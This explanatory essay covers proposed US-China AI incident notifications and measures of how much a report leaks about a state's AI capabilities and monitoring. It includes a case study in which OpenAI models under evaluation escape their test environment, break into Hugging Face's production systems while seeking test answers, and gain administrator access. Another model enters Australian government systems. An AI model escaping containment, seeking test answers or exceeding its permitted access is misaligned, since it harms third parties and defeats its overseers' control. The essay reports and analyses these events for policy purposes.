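# What AI incident reports reveal about a state's capabilities and security

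## Incident notifications between rival states

In an AI incident notification, one government tells another that a serious incident involving an AI system has happened or is under way. The receiving government can then protect its networks, check its models for the same fault, and avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union kept crisis lines open during the Cold War for similar reasons, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

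The two countries also compete in AI, which makes warnings risky to send. Suppose American officials warn Beijing that an unreleased model escaped from a test and broke into a company's servers. Beijing also learns that an American developer has a model able to do this, that the developer's containment failed, and perhaps how long the model ran before anybody noticed. Leakage is what a rival learns about the reporter from a notification, beyond what it already knew. The reporter is the state that sends the notification, together with the companies whose information it passes on. The rival is the receiving state, which competes with the reporter and may use the information against the reporter. Either country can be the reporter or the rival.

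No AI incident notification between rival states is public. Anyone studying what one would reveal about a state's capabilities and security has to use related documents, mainly accounts of AI incidents that companies and government agencies have written for other readers.

### Notifications, regulatory reports and public accounts

An incident report, in the broad sense, is any written account of an AI incident, whoever the reader is. When a company reports to its own regulator or to the police, officials have legal power over it and can ask for more detail or punish a late or false account. But they don't compete with the company, and they usually have some duty to keep business and security information confidential, so the company can be specific without much risk.

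When a company publishes an account of an incident, it largely decides what to include and when to release it. It writes for customers, investors, journalists and other firms' security staff, and it has to assume that foreign intelligence services will read the account too. Every rival state has the contents on the day of publication, so a government that later repeats those facts in a notification gives away little more than official confirmation of them.

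A notification to a rival state is harder to write than a report to a regulator. Both recipients need facts specific enough to act on, but the rival is the reader the sender least wants to give them to. Unless the two states agree otherwise, the sender does not have to answer follow-up questions, and the recipient may share any answers with its intelligence services. In most cases, the sending government is also passing on what a private developer has told it, and the developer may still be working out what happened.

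This difference is why Karson and Koh use the word "notification" in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They prefer it to "reporting", which sounds like something a regulator demands, because the exchange they have in mind is voluntary. They start from distinctions that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, draws between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

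### The US-China channel

The channel grew out of meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in 2026. Karson and Koh recount that after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state groups. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, at talks before the Washington summit, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to count as national security threats.

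*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, said on 25 September that the leaders had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that night, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and a channel.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes short, nearly identical texts from the two governments. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese State Council's version uses "AI" instead. The next exchange in the dialogue is due "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the State Council's. The Chinese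 foreign ministry's one-page statement gave little detail, the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). It also mentioned a separate, planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries.

Bessent has given the fullest public description of the channel's purpose. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He wanted the dialogue around it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), either government should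 be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its own models.

How much an incident notification reveals about the government sending it depends partly on whose model was involved. A government reveals fairly little about itself when it passes on news that a criminal gang has misused somebody else's model. If it warns of an accident with its own country's models, however, it is disclosing information about its own developers, sometimes including systems that no outsider has seen.

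Much of the design was still open in mid-November. Just after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that outsiders could not tell which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would put in a notification. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what would qualify as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a shared idea of how to respond, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

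Each of these gaps affects how much a rival learns. A low threshold means frequent notifications, which a rival can piece together over time. Staffing determines who reads the message first, and AI engineers will learn more from it than a duty diplomat will. If an alert leads to questions, the reporting state ends up disclosing more than the first message contained.

The two sides seem to want different things from the channel. Some Chinese expectations appear in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), an October piece by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account with ties to China's state broadcaster. It calls for firm rules on which incidents the two sides must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if one fails to. It argues that without notifications there is no record of past cases, and without a record nobody can work out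 how the risks develop. A channel built on that plan would collect detailed case histories. American officials have sounded warier of commitments. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. He would probably see a penalty for failing to notify as that kind of drift.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The story does not mention the incident channel. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models,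 so the official who has done most to promote the channel in public regards China as a rival. The wider mood seems to have been mixed too, judging by Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published on the day of the meeting.

As of 24 November the dialogue had apparently not yet taken place; Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described it as set for that month. The article, an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should cover next, welcomes the channel as a good first step but points out that notification takes effect only after something has gone wrong. Public confirmation that the November session took place is hard to find. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

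### The IAPS proposals

The governments have published only a sentence or two, but researchers at IAPS have tried to describe a working channel. Karson and Koh wrote after the May summit, when no channel for AI incidents existed, and began with the defects of the existing lines. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The people who answer such lines also lack the expertise to judge a technical message about an AI system, and the two governments have no agreed definitions or procedures.

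The proposed channel is deliberately modest. It would connect only the United States and China, would be voluntary, and would impose no enforceable commitments. Civilian agencies would run it, because governments tend to cut military contacts first when they quarrel. It would carry only factual, technical information about incidents. The two sides would handle attribution, intelligence exchange and general disputes about AI policy elsewhere. They would keep the channel working through small exchanges outside emergencies.

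Karson and Koh are concerned with incidents that both governments would regard as a common danger, such as misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions, loss of control, theft of a model by a third party, or accidental harm across a border. They exclude hostile acts by a state. They also exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance, because their definition of an AI incident requires a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response.

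They also suggest which agencies might handle the notifications. On the American side, the State Department could lead, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with the leading developers. On the Chinese side, it could be the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. An American notification would then go from a developer through CAISI and the diplomats to the office in Beijing that knows most about China's own models. That route is sensible for a warning, but it also gives the text to the readers best able to draw inferences from it.

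The principles require that the channel grant "no asymmetric advantage" to either side. Karson and Koh see a key concern on the American side that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, and they think the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally at risk. They do not examine what the technical facts themselves would reveal. Leaving out attribution and intelligence makes the channel less political, and voluntary participation lets a state withhold whatever it considers too sensitive. But the remaining facts, such as what the model did, on which systems, and for how long, are the ones a rival's analysts would most like to have. Even under symmetric rules, if both countries fill in the same form honestly, the one with more capable unreleased models gives away more.

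A later IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, is more ambitious. It recommends a standing body modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. The body would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, establish notification procedures, and hold consultations and reviews after an incident. Its subgroups would bring in industry and cover both military and non-military matters, whereas the earlier proposal kept the channel itself in civilian hands. The two proposals are compatible, since the broader dialogue could include a narrow alert line. The post-incident review would affect leakage most, because the rival could ask about whatever the first message left vague.

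According to EconoTimes, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that does not reveal sensitive details. Whether such information exists, and how useful it would be to the recipient, depends on what a competent reader can infer from facts that seem harmless.

### What a rival could learn

An incident notification can give a rival state five kinds of knowledge. The most obvious is what the reporter's models can do. A description of what a model did in an incident sets a minimum for its capabilities. This is most revealing for an internal-only model, one that a developer runs inside the company and has not released. Outsiders can test a released model themselves, but they may not even know that an internal-only model exists.

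A rival could also learn how many copies of a model are running, on how much computing power, and in how many organisations. Companies guard these figures, but an incident report can disclose some of them when it gives the number of systems or accounts involved.

Monitoring coverage is the share of a developer's or a state's AI activity that people or software watch closely enough to notice an incident. Every incident report gives some evidence of this coverage, because the way somebody noticed the incident suggests where they were looking. Anyone planning to steal or tamper with a model would want to know which parts of the network nobody watches.

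Weaknesses are the security flaws that the incident exposed and any similar flaws a reader might reasonably expect elsewhere. Response speed is how long the responsible organisation took to notice the incident (the detection delay), then to contain it, and then to tell others. A flaw may be fixed within days of its discovery, but an organisation's emergency habits probably change more slowly, so an old response timeline can stay useful to a rival after the flaw is fixed.

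A single sentence can reveal several of these. If the sender writes that an unreleased model was active on a partner's servers over a weekend before staff intervened, the reader learns something about capability, monitoring and response speed. The sender may have meant only to say when the incident happened.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The best documented case for testing such readings is an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The intruders turned out to be AI models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing for hacking ability. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software inside OpenAI's research environment. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

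- 8 July: OpenAI models under evaluation reached the public internet.
- 11 to 13 July: the models compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the machines that run its live service.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose models were behind it.
- 19 and 20 July: OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems, connected it to the intrusion and informed Hugging Face.
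- 21 July: OpenAI publicly named its models as the source.
- 26 August: OpenAI published the technical report, which runs to more than thirty pages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered it the same day.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 shows what an incident looks like to a victim that nobody has warned. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but not which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In fact the models were inside a developer's own testing programme. Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the matter to law enforcement, as one would with a crime. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, its officials could have spent those days asking which government was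 attacking them, the kind of misreading LaRoche worries about.

Five days later, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026) attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Readers could easily have concluded that a stronger product was about to go on sale. On 28 July OpenAI added that the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Early accounts of an incident contain loose wording like this because people write them in a hurry, and a quick warning between governments would have the same problem.

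These are all public company reports, so they are only a proxy for notifications between states. Both companies are American, and neither was writing to a foreign government. The closest thing to a notification is the message of 20 July, in which the organisation whose models had done the damage told the affected organisation directly, before telling the public, but the recipient was a business partner. It also isn't obvious that the intrusion would have met the IAPS definition of an incident, since Hugging Face had contained it without any urgent, large-scale public response.

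Using OpenAI's report as a stand-in for a government notification probably overstates leakage in most respects. OpenAI took more than a month over its technical report and wrote it partly to share lessons with the rest of the industry, whereas a government sending an urgent alert would know less and want to say less. A company may also have commercial reasons to advertise its models' capabilities, and OpenAI described the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". An official writing to Beijing would have good reason to leave that phrase out. The comparison can also understate leakage, because a state reads a notification alongside its own intelligence, and even a date or a model's name may reveal something that an ordinary reader of a company's website could not infer.

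An AI incident has already reached into another country's government systems. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has said that one of its models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia is a US ally, so anything its officials learned about American models from the incident went to a friendly government.

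## How much a report tells a rival: defining and estimating leakage

Leakage is the change that a report makes to a rival's beliefs about the reporter. It is measured from the rival's baseline, which is what the rival already knows from published benchmarks, products, news and its own intelligence. If analysts in Beijing were already sure that American developers had models able to break into servers, a notification describing such a break-in would barely change their view, but it would matter a great deal if they had doubted it. What Australian officials could learn from the Medicare incident likewise depended on what they already knew about OpenAI's models.

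The change in belief is usually partial. An analyst who thought something fairly likely comes to think it very likely, or drops a theory she had half believed. A change toward a false belief also counts as leakage, since her government will act on it as readily as on a correct one. The notification is meant to share facts about the danger itself, such as the address of a server that is spreading malicious code. Those facts count as leakage only to the extent that they also change what the rival believes about the reporting state.

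### Leakage, secrecy and harm

A document's classification is a poor measure of leakage. An American official could stamp "secret" on a message naming OpenAI's models as the Hugging Face intruders, but a rival would learn almost nothing new from it. Even a fact that nobody has published may leak little, because a rival may already have guessed it.

Unclassified facts, however, can reveal a good deal to a rival. *Understanding OPSEC* (2023), an operations security bulletin from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies (ODNI), tells organisations to protect "critical information", meaning anything an adversary could use "by itself or in aggregate". Such information need not be classified, and the bulletin's examples include research and development and financial information.

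The harm a report does is also distinct from how much it changes a rival's beliefs. Suppose a report mentions which of eight equally likely programming languages a developer used for a test script. The rival goes from a one-in-eight guess to certainty, which is a large change of belief, but can probably do nothing with the information.

### A worked example

Suppose the rival wonders whether the reporter has an internal-only model that can break into a well-defended company without human help. Call that capability $C$. A serious incident has happened, and the notification about it, $R$, describes such a break-in. The rival's analysts put the probability of reading such a description at 0.9 if the reporter has the capability and 0.1 if it does not. The second figure is above zero because the reporter might have overlooked a human operator or be exaggerating.

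By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the capability is the old probability multiplied by the chance of reading such a report if the capability exists, divided by the overall chance of reading such a report.

$$P(C \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(R \mid C)\,P(C) + P(R \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}$$

The arithmetic is simpler in odds. The description is nine times as likely if the state has the capability as if it doesn't, so reading it multiplies the rival's odds by nine. A rival who started at 60% had odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 13.5 to 1, or 93%. A rival who started at 95% had odds of 19 to 1, which become 171 to 1, or 99.4%.

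That is the effect of one message. A government drafting a standard form for future notifications doesn't yet know what they will contain, so it needs an average over all the messages the rival might receive. The usual average is mutual information, which is based on entropy, $H$, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty and a settled question has none. If $X$ is the true answer and $Y$ is the message, mutual information is the uncertainty about $X$ before the rival sees $Y$ minus the average uncertainty left afterward.

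$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x) \qquad I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

For simplicity, the example has only two possible messages, one that describes the break-in and one that doesn't. The rival at 60% starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty and has 0.46 left on average after reading the message, so it can expect to gain 0.51 bits. The rival at 95% starts with 0.29 bits, has 0.17 left on average, and can expect to gain about 0.12.

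| Rival's baseline for the capability | After a report describing the break-in | After a report without that description | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% | 0.21 bits |
| 60% | 93% | 14% | 0.51 bits |
| 95% | 99.4% | 68% | 0.12 bits |

The sceptical rival in the top row has the estimate that would jump the most after reading the description, by 40 percentage points. But the rival sees only an 18% chance of receiving that report, so the average jump is modest.

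In the bottom row, a report without the description lowers the confident rival's estimate from 95% to 68% and raises its uncertainty from 0.29 bits to 0.91. Subtracting the new uncertainty from the old would give negative leakage, as though the report had taken information away. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) discusses a program with the same problem. The program's secret has three possible values, with probabilities of 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and its output rules out the most likely one. The attacker's uncertainty rises from 0.67 bits to 1, even though the attacker has plainly learned something.

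The proposed remedy is to keep two sets of probabilities. The first represents what the attacker believed, which guides its choices. The second represents the best available account of the truth once the message is out, and the analyst uses it to score those choices. Scored this way, the surprising report gives the confident rival about 0.53 bits, while the report it expected gives it 0.05.

Soares and colleagues also explain that an average over all possible outputs helps someone decide whether to run a system, while a measurement of one output helps someone monitor a run in progress. A government would want the average when it designs a reporting form and the single-output measurement when it reviews a draft report. The two measurements can conflict. In one of their examples, engineers add a second layer of random noise to the answers from a health database. The extra noise makes the data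 safer on average, but in one possible run it flips a wrong answer back to the right one.

The reporter usually knows the true answer, so it can also check whether the rival's new belief is correct. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, argue for measuring accuracy instead of uncertainty, because an attacker may start from false assumptions. Suppose the reporter has no such model, and its staff failed to notice a human operator. A rival whose belief that the model exists rises from 60% to 93% is then more certain but further from the truth. The reporter has revealed no real capability, but it may have persuaded the rival to speed up its own programme.

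### Why bits are not enough

The work by Soares and colleagues belongs to quantitative information flow, a branch of computer science that measures how much a program's visible behaviour reveals about its secret inputs. The theory describes a program as a table that lists, for each possible secret, the probability of each output. The same kind of table can describe a reporting procedure, where the secret is the true state of the reporter's models and defences and the output is the text the rival receives.

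Early work in the field measured leakage in bits of mutual information. Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist at Florida International University, objected that this measure can be a bad guide to danger. In one of his examples, a program reveals a 64-bit secret number completely whenever the number is divisible by eight, and otherwise reveals almost nothing. It leaks about eight bits on average, roughly the same as a program that always reveals the same eight bits of the secret. But an attacker gets the entire secret from the first program one time in eight, while a single guess against the second has about one chance in 72 quadrillion of being right.

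Smith proposed min-entropy leakage, which compares the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try before and after seeing the output, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. In the worked example, the rival that starts out 60% confident that the capability exists would guess that it does and be right 60% of the time. After seeing a report, it would be right 90% of the time on average, so the leakage is $\log_2(0.9/0.6)$, or 0.58 bits. For the rival that starts at 95%, the leakage is exactly zero. Even a report without the description would lower its confidence only to 68%, so it would make the same guess whichever report it saw.

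A rival may want something other than the right answer in one try. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, with Smith among them, introduced a broader measure called g-leakage. Its user writes down a gain function, $g(w,x)$, for how much the attacker gains from taking action $w$ when the truth is $x$. The attacker's position is worth the expected gain from its best available action:

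$$V_g = \max_w \sum_x p(x)\,g(w,x)$$

The g-leakage is the average increase in that value once the attacker has seen the output. It depends on what the attacker can do, and a small change in the attacker's beliefs can do a lot of harm.

Suppose the rival's intelligence service is considering stealing a model from a developer at a weekend. If nobody is watching, the theft succeeds and is worth 1 unit to the rival. If somebody is watching, the developer catches the thieves and the resulting scandal is worth −3. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the rival thinks the chance of an unwatched weekend is above 75%. At 70%, it does nothing. Then it reads a passing mention in a notification that staff noticed the incident on a Monday morning, and raises its estimate to 80%. The theft is now worth attempting, even though the rival's uncertainty has fallen by only 0.16 bits,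 from 0.88 to 0.72, which is about a twentieth of what it learned from the name of the programming language.

The original g-leakage used the ratio of the values before and after. That ratio is undefined in the theft example, because the rival's position was worth nothing beforehand. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues) develops a version that uses the difference instead. In its example, 1,000 users each have a random ten-bit password, and a program reveals one user's password. An attacker who wants the whole list is now 1,024 times likelier to guess it, but still has almost no chance. An attacker who needs only one account is also 1,024 times likelier to succeed, and is now certain to. The ratios are equal, so only the differences show that the second attacker is the greater threat. The paper also notes that going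 from almost no chance to 30% is more serious than going from 40% to 70%, although the differences are about equal, so it seems sensible to look at both the ratio and the difference.

A reporter who knows neither the rival's baseline nor its aims can still put a ceiling on the ratio. The reporter adds up the largest probability in each column of the table (one column per possible message), then takes the logarithm of the sum. In the worked example the sum is 0.9 plus 0.9, or 1.8, so the report can't multiply the rival's expected gain by more than 1.8, whatever the baseline or gain function.

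Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist, proved that any useful database will leak something to a reader with the right prior knowledge. Likewise, an incident report could help a rival estimate something it never mentions, such as the size of a computing cluster, if the rival already knows how the incident relates to it. Alvim and colleagues showed that this indirect leakage also stays below the ceiling. An answer chosen from four options can therefore multiply a rival's expected gain by at most four on any subject, whereas free text has no such limit in practice.

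The ceiling does not hold when wrong guesses carry a penalty, as they do in the theft example. Failed spying usually carries one, so this exception probably covers the cases a government cares about most. In those cases, anyone estimating leakage still has to consider what the rival would do.

### Reviewing a draft before sending it

Nobody has the numbers needed to apply these measures to a real notification. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) describes how to estimate leakage from a large sample of secrets and the outputs they led to, but no collection of past notifications between rivals exists to sample from. The reporter can instead give its draft to people who know roughly what the rival knows and see what they conclude.

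British statisticians have done this with census data. *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes how the Office for National Statistics (ONS) asked eighteen "friendly intruders" to try to identify real people in 89 draft tables before publication. Each had a twenty-minute briefing and about three and a half hours to work, with the tables on one laptop and internet access on another. They recorded every claim, the table cell it was based on and how confident they were. Staff then compared each claim with the scanned census form.

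The intruders made more than fifty claims. Of those they made with at least 80% confidence, 47% were correct. Some intruders had misread a table, and some had forgotten what they had put on their own form. The claims clustered in a few tables, nearly all of which included age and sex. The ONS gave such tables priority when it revised the designs. Tudor and colleagues recorded the intruders' confidence, the truth of each claim and its place in the tables, and reviewers of a notification need the same three records.

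Reviewers would first list the questions a rival is likely to bring to the report, covering capability, scale, monitoring, weaknesses and speed of response. For each question, they would note what the rival might do differently if it knew the answer. The resulting list is a rough gain function, and it keeps reviewers from spending time on details that matter little to a rival, such as the programming language.

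The next step is to write down the baseline as a probability for each question, with a date and the evidence behind it. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for microdata produced from social survey data* (2026) has British government statisticians start in much the same way, by setting out what an intruder might already know and what other information the intruder could match against the data. It also says that they should now assume specialists with specialist tools, rather than the government analyst with ordinary office tools and a few hours to spare whom they would have pictured twenty years ago. A state with its own AI laboratories certainly has such specialists and tools.

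The exercise has an old military precedent. *The Yale Report*, by Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, describes a 627-page estimate of the United States' own combat forces as of 1 September 1951, which a team compiled from open sources. A baseline for AI would be shorter but would go out of date much faster.

The readers, who should be analysts who have seen only public material, then give a probability for each question before they open the draft and another after reading it. Such readers are hard to find because they need clearance to read the draft but must not know the answers. The ONS had a similar difficulty and had to recruit from its own staff and contractors, many of whom knew the census well.

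Last, the reviewers trace each change to a field, meaning one item of information in the report, such as the time of detection or the model involved. Asking the readers which words caused the change is quick, but giving a second group the same draft with one field removed is more reliable, because the first group can't forget what it has read. The table below shows a possible record, with invented percentages, for the earlier example of the unreleased model on a partner's servers.

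| Rival's question | Before | After | Change in odds | Field responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a developer have an internal-only model that can do this? | 60% | 93% | ×9 | Model status |
| Do outside partners run internal-only models? | 25% | 80% | ×12 | Location |
| Do the developer's systems go unwatched at weekends? | 50% | 80% | ×4 | Time |

The weekend field changes the odds least, but only this field takes the rival past the 75% at which theft becomes worthwhile. A reviewer who ranked the fields by size of change would start with the partner's servers instead. Someone who knows the true answers should then mark which changes are correct, because a false belief may call for an extra sentence of explanation and a correct one for a vaguer field.

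According to the Government Analysis Function, if intruders in a test make many correct identifications, the protection is too weak, but if they make none, it may be either right or excessive. If test readers learn nothing about the reporter from a draft, the draft may also be of little use to the recipient.

### Where the review can go wrong

The baseline is a guess about what the rival already believes, and a bad guess distorts every estimate that depends on it. If the reporter assumes the rival is 95% sure of a capability when the rival is only 60% sure, it will estimate the expected leakage at 0.12 bits instead of 0.51. The rival's private knowledge may also be wrong. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone built a leakage measure for attackers whose outside information is inaccurate, misleading or out of date, as much intelligence seems to be.

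Officials are likely to be too sure of their guesses. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 probability judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave 10% were true 32% of the time, so they were more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones. An official who is "90% sure Beijing knows this already" should probably be much less sure. These were quick survey answers, and considered analysis may do better. The article cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. The survey results may also not carry over to states such as China, according to the article, so they are weak evidence about how a Chinese reader would react.

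The change in odds is a partial remedy, because the reporter can apply it to several baselines. If a field multiplies the odds by nine, it raises a rival's estimate from 10% to 50%, from 60% to 93%, or from 95% to 99.4%, and the reporter can ask whether any of those increases would change the rival's behaviour. This works only if the rival reads the sentence as the test readers did, which it may not if it has intercepted the partner's emails.

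Reviewers who know that a fact is secret may also overrate it. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on judgements about American foreign policy. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. The experiments measured how good people thought the information was, not how much they thought it would tell an adversary, so applying the result to leakage reviews is a plausible extrapolation. The main protection is to use readers who have seen only public material, since they don't know which sentences contain secrets. The same bias may affect the recipient. Officials in Beijing might trust a sentence sent over a confidential channel more than the same sentence on a company's website, so the test readers should see the draft as the rival would, marked as a private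 message from the reporting government.

Test readers can miss things, too. Tudor and colleagues suspected that some of their intruders identified someone but didn't look for what else the tables revealed about that person. Eighteen people who each have an afternoon are a weak substitute for an intelligence service, which can keep a text for years and reread it whenever new information appears.

### What can be done in advance

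The census exercise took about 63 hours of reading, not counting the checks. During an incident, a government may have one or two hours. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* points out that stress and lack of time make officials fall back on intuition, and its data show that they perform worst when they rely on it.

Officials can do most of the work long before an incident, because it doesn't depend on the details. They can list the rival's questions and judge which answers would change its behaviour. They can also write the baseline, if somebody updates it whenever a developer releases a major model or publishes an account of an incident. They can clear a pool of readers, which needs to be fairly large because anyone who has reviewed one confidential draft will have seen more than public material when the next one comes. Training the readers needn't take long, since *The World Is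 More Uncertain Than You Think* found that two minutes of instruction significantly reduced officials' overconfidence.

The standard form is the best thing to test early. Staff can fill it in for a range of invented incidents, give the results to readers, and see which fields regularly reveal too much. Averaging the leakage across these incidents gives the measure that Soares and colleagues recommend for deciding whether to use a system at all. Testing early also lets the two halves of the government argue about wording before anyone is waiting for a warning.

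During an emergency, the drafter can then concentrate on whatever departs from the tested form, particularly free text. Two readers from the pool could give their before-and-after estimates in half an hour. An AI model running on the government's own machines, with access only to public documents, could serve as another reader at any hour, although no published test shows how closely its conclusions would match those of a rival's analysts. If there isn't time even for that, the drafter can send the fields that have already passed review and hold the rest for a second message.

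## What a report shows about model capability

A model that has broken into a company's servers can do so again, at least under similar conditions. The incident shows only the minimum of its ability, because the model might have managed something harder if its task had required it.

An analyst in Beijing reading a notification of such a break-in would look first at what the AI did and ignore the adjectives describing it. The victim's identity would help her judge the AI's capability, since some companies defend themselves better than others. Hugging Face had its own security team, but OpenAI's models still got into its live systems.

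An analyst would then look for the conditions under which the model worked, because they affect what the incident shows about its minimum capability. Developers train released models to refuse hacking requests and add software that blocks such requests. If those safeguards were off, the incident shows what the model can do, but not what a paying customer could get it to do. Running time and human help also matter, because a model can solve problems over days of reasoning that it could not solve in an hour, and a person may have done the hardest step.

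A success is also weaker evidence of capability if it took many attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two out of ten runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in three out of ten. A report on one of the successful runs would look the same as a report on a model that succeeds every time.

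The analyst can learn from the model's name whether the ability is already public. But she can usually test a released model only with its safeguards on. If the model is internal-only, the notification may be her only evidence.

### OpenAI's disclosures in order

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed most of the conditions its models had been running under. They had reduced refusals, a lot of computing power and none of the usual blocking software. They had targeted Hugging Face on their own initiative, looking for the answers to a hacking test. The statement was vaguer about how much of the work was done by GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and how much by the stronger "pre-release" model.

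In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander admits he guessed that the unnamed model was GPT-6. He withdrew the guess after learning from OpenAI's 28 July update that it was a research prototype. He then suggested it might be one of the very big models that companies sometimes use mainly to create training data for other models. On 26 August, OpenAI disclosed that the prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so he was probably wrong about the size too. Unless they had a source inside the company, a rival's analysts would have had little better information in those weeks. If they had made the first guess, their government might have rushed its own programme, wrongly expecting a launch.

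The correction of 28 July removed the false hint about a release date, but it also revealed that OpenAI had a model that outperformed its products and no plan to sell it. A rival that assumes American capability is a few months ahead of the products on sale could therefore miss some of the strongest models.

The documents of 26 August established which model did what. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, attributes most of the activity to the prototype. The OpenAI technical report adds that only a few staff used the prototype, and that the company had trained it to improve persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Its agents reproduced an attack that the prototype's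 agents had already worked out, and copied some private data. Reproducing a known attack demonstrates a lower minimum level of capability than inventing one does.

The remarks about size and training may be the most useful in either document to a competing laboratory. If the prototype was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, its advantage probably came from how OpenAI trained it, and OpenAI had named two aims of that training. This gives competitors a hint about what to try, although OpenAI did not define "scale" or describe the training, and it removed some training details from the outside investigators' report. In the discussion below *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wondered whether the limits on the investigators' access were mostly meant to protect research secrets.

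The technical report also disclosed a second internal-only model, from the same family as OpenAI's next product, Astra. On 19 July, the model's agents gained administrator access inside OpenAI's own systems using material that earlier agents had left behind, so the incident is weaker evidence of their skill than it first appears. This model took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's 28 July assurance that no model planned for upcoming release had helped to exploit Hugging Face was accurate. But a reader who relied on that assurance would not have known that a model from Astra's family was already running in July.

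### The benchmark figures

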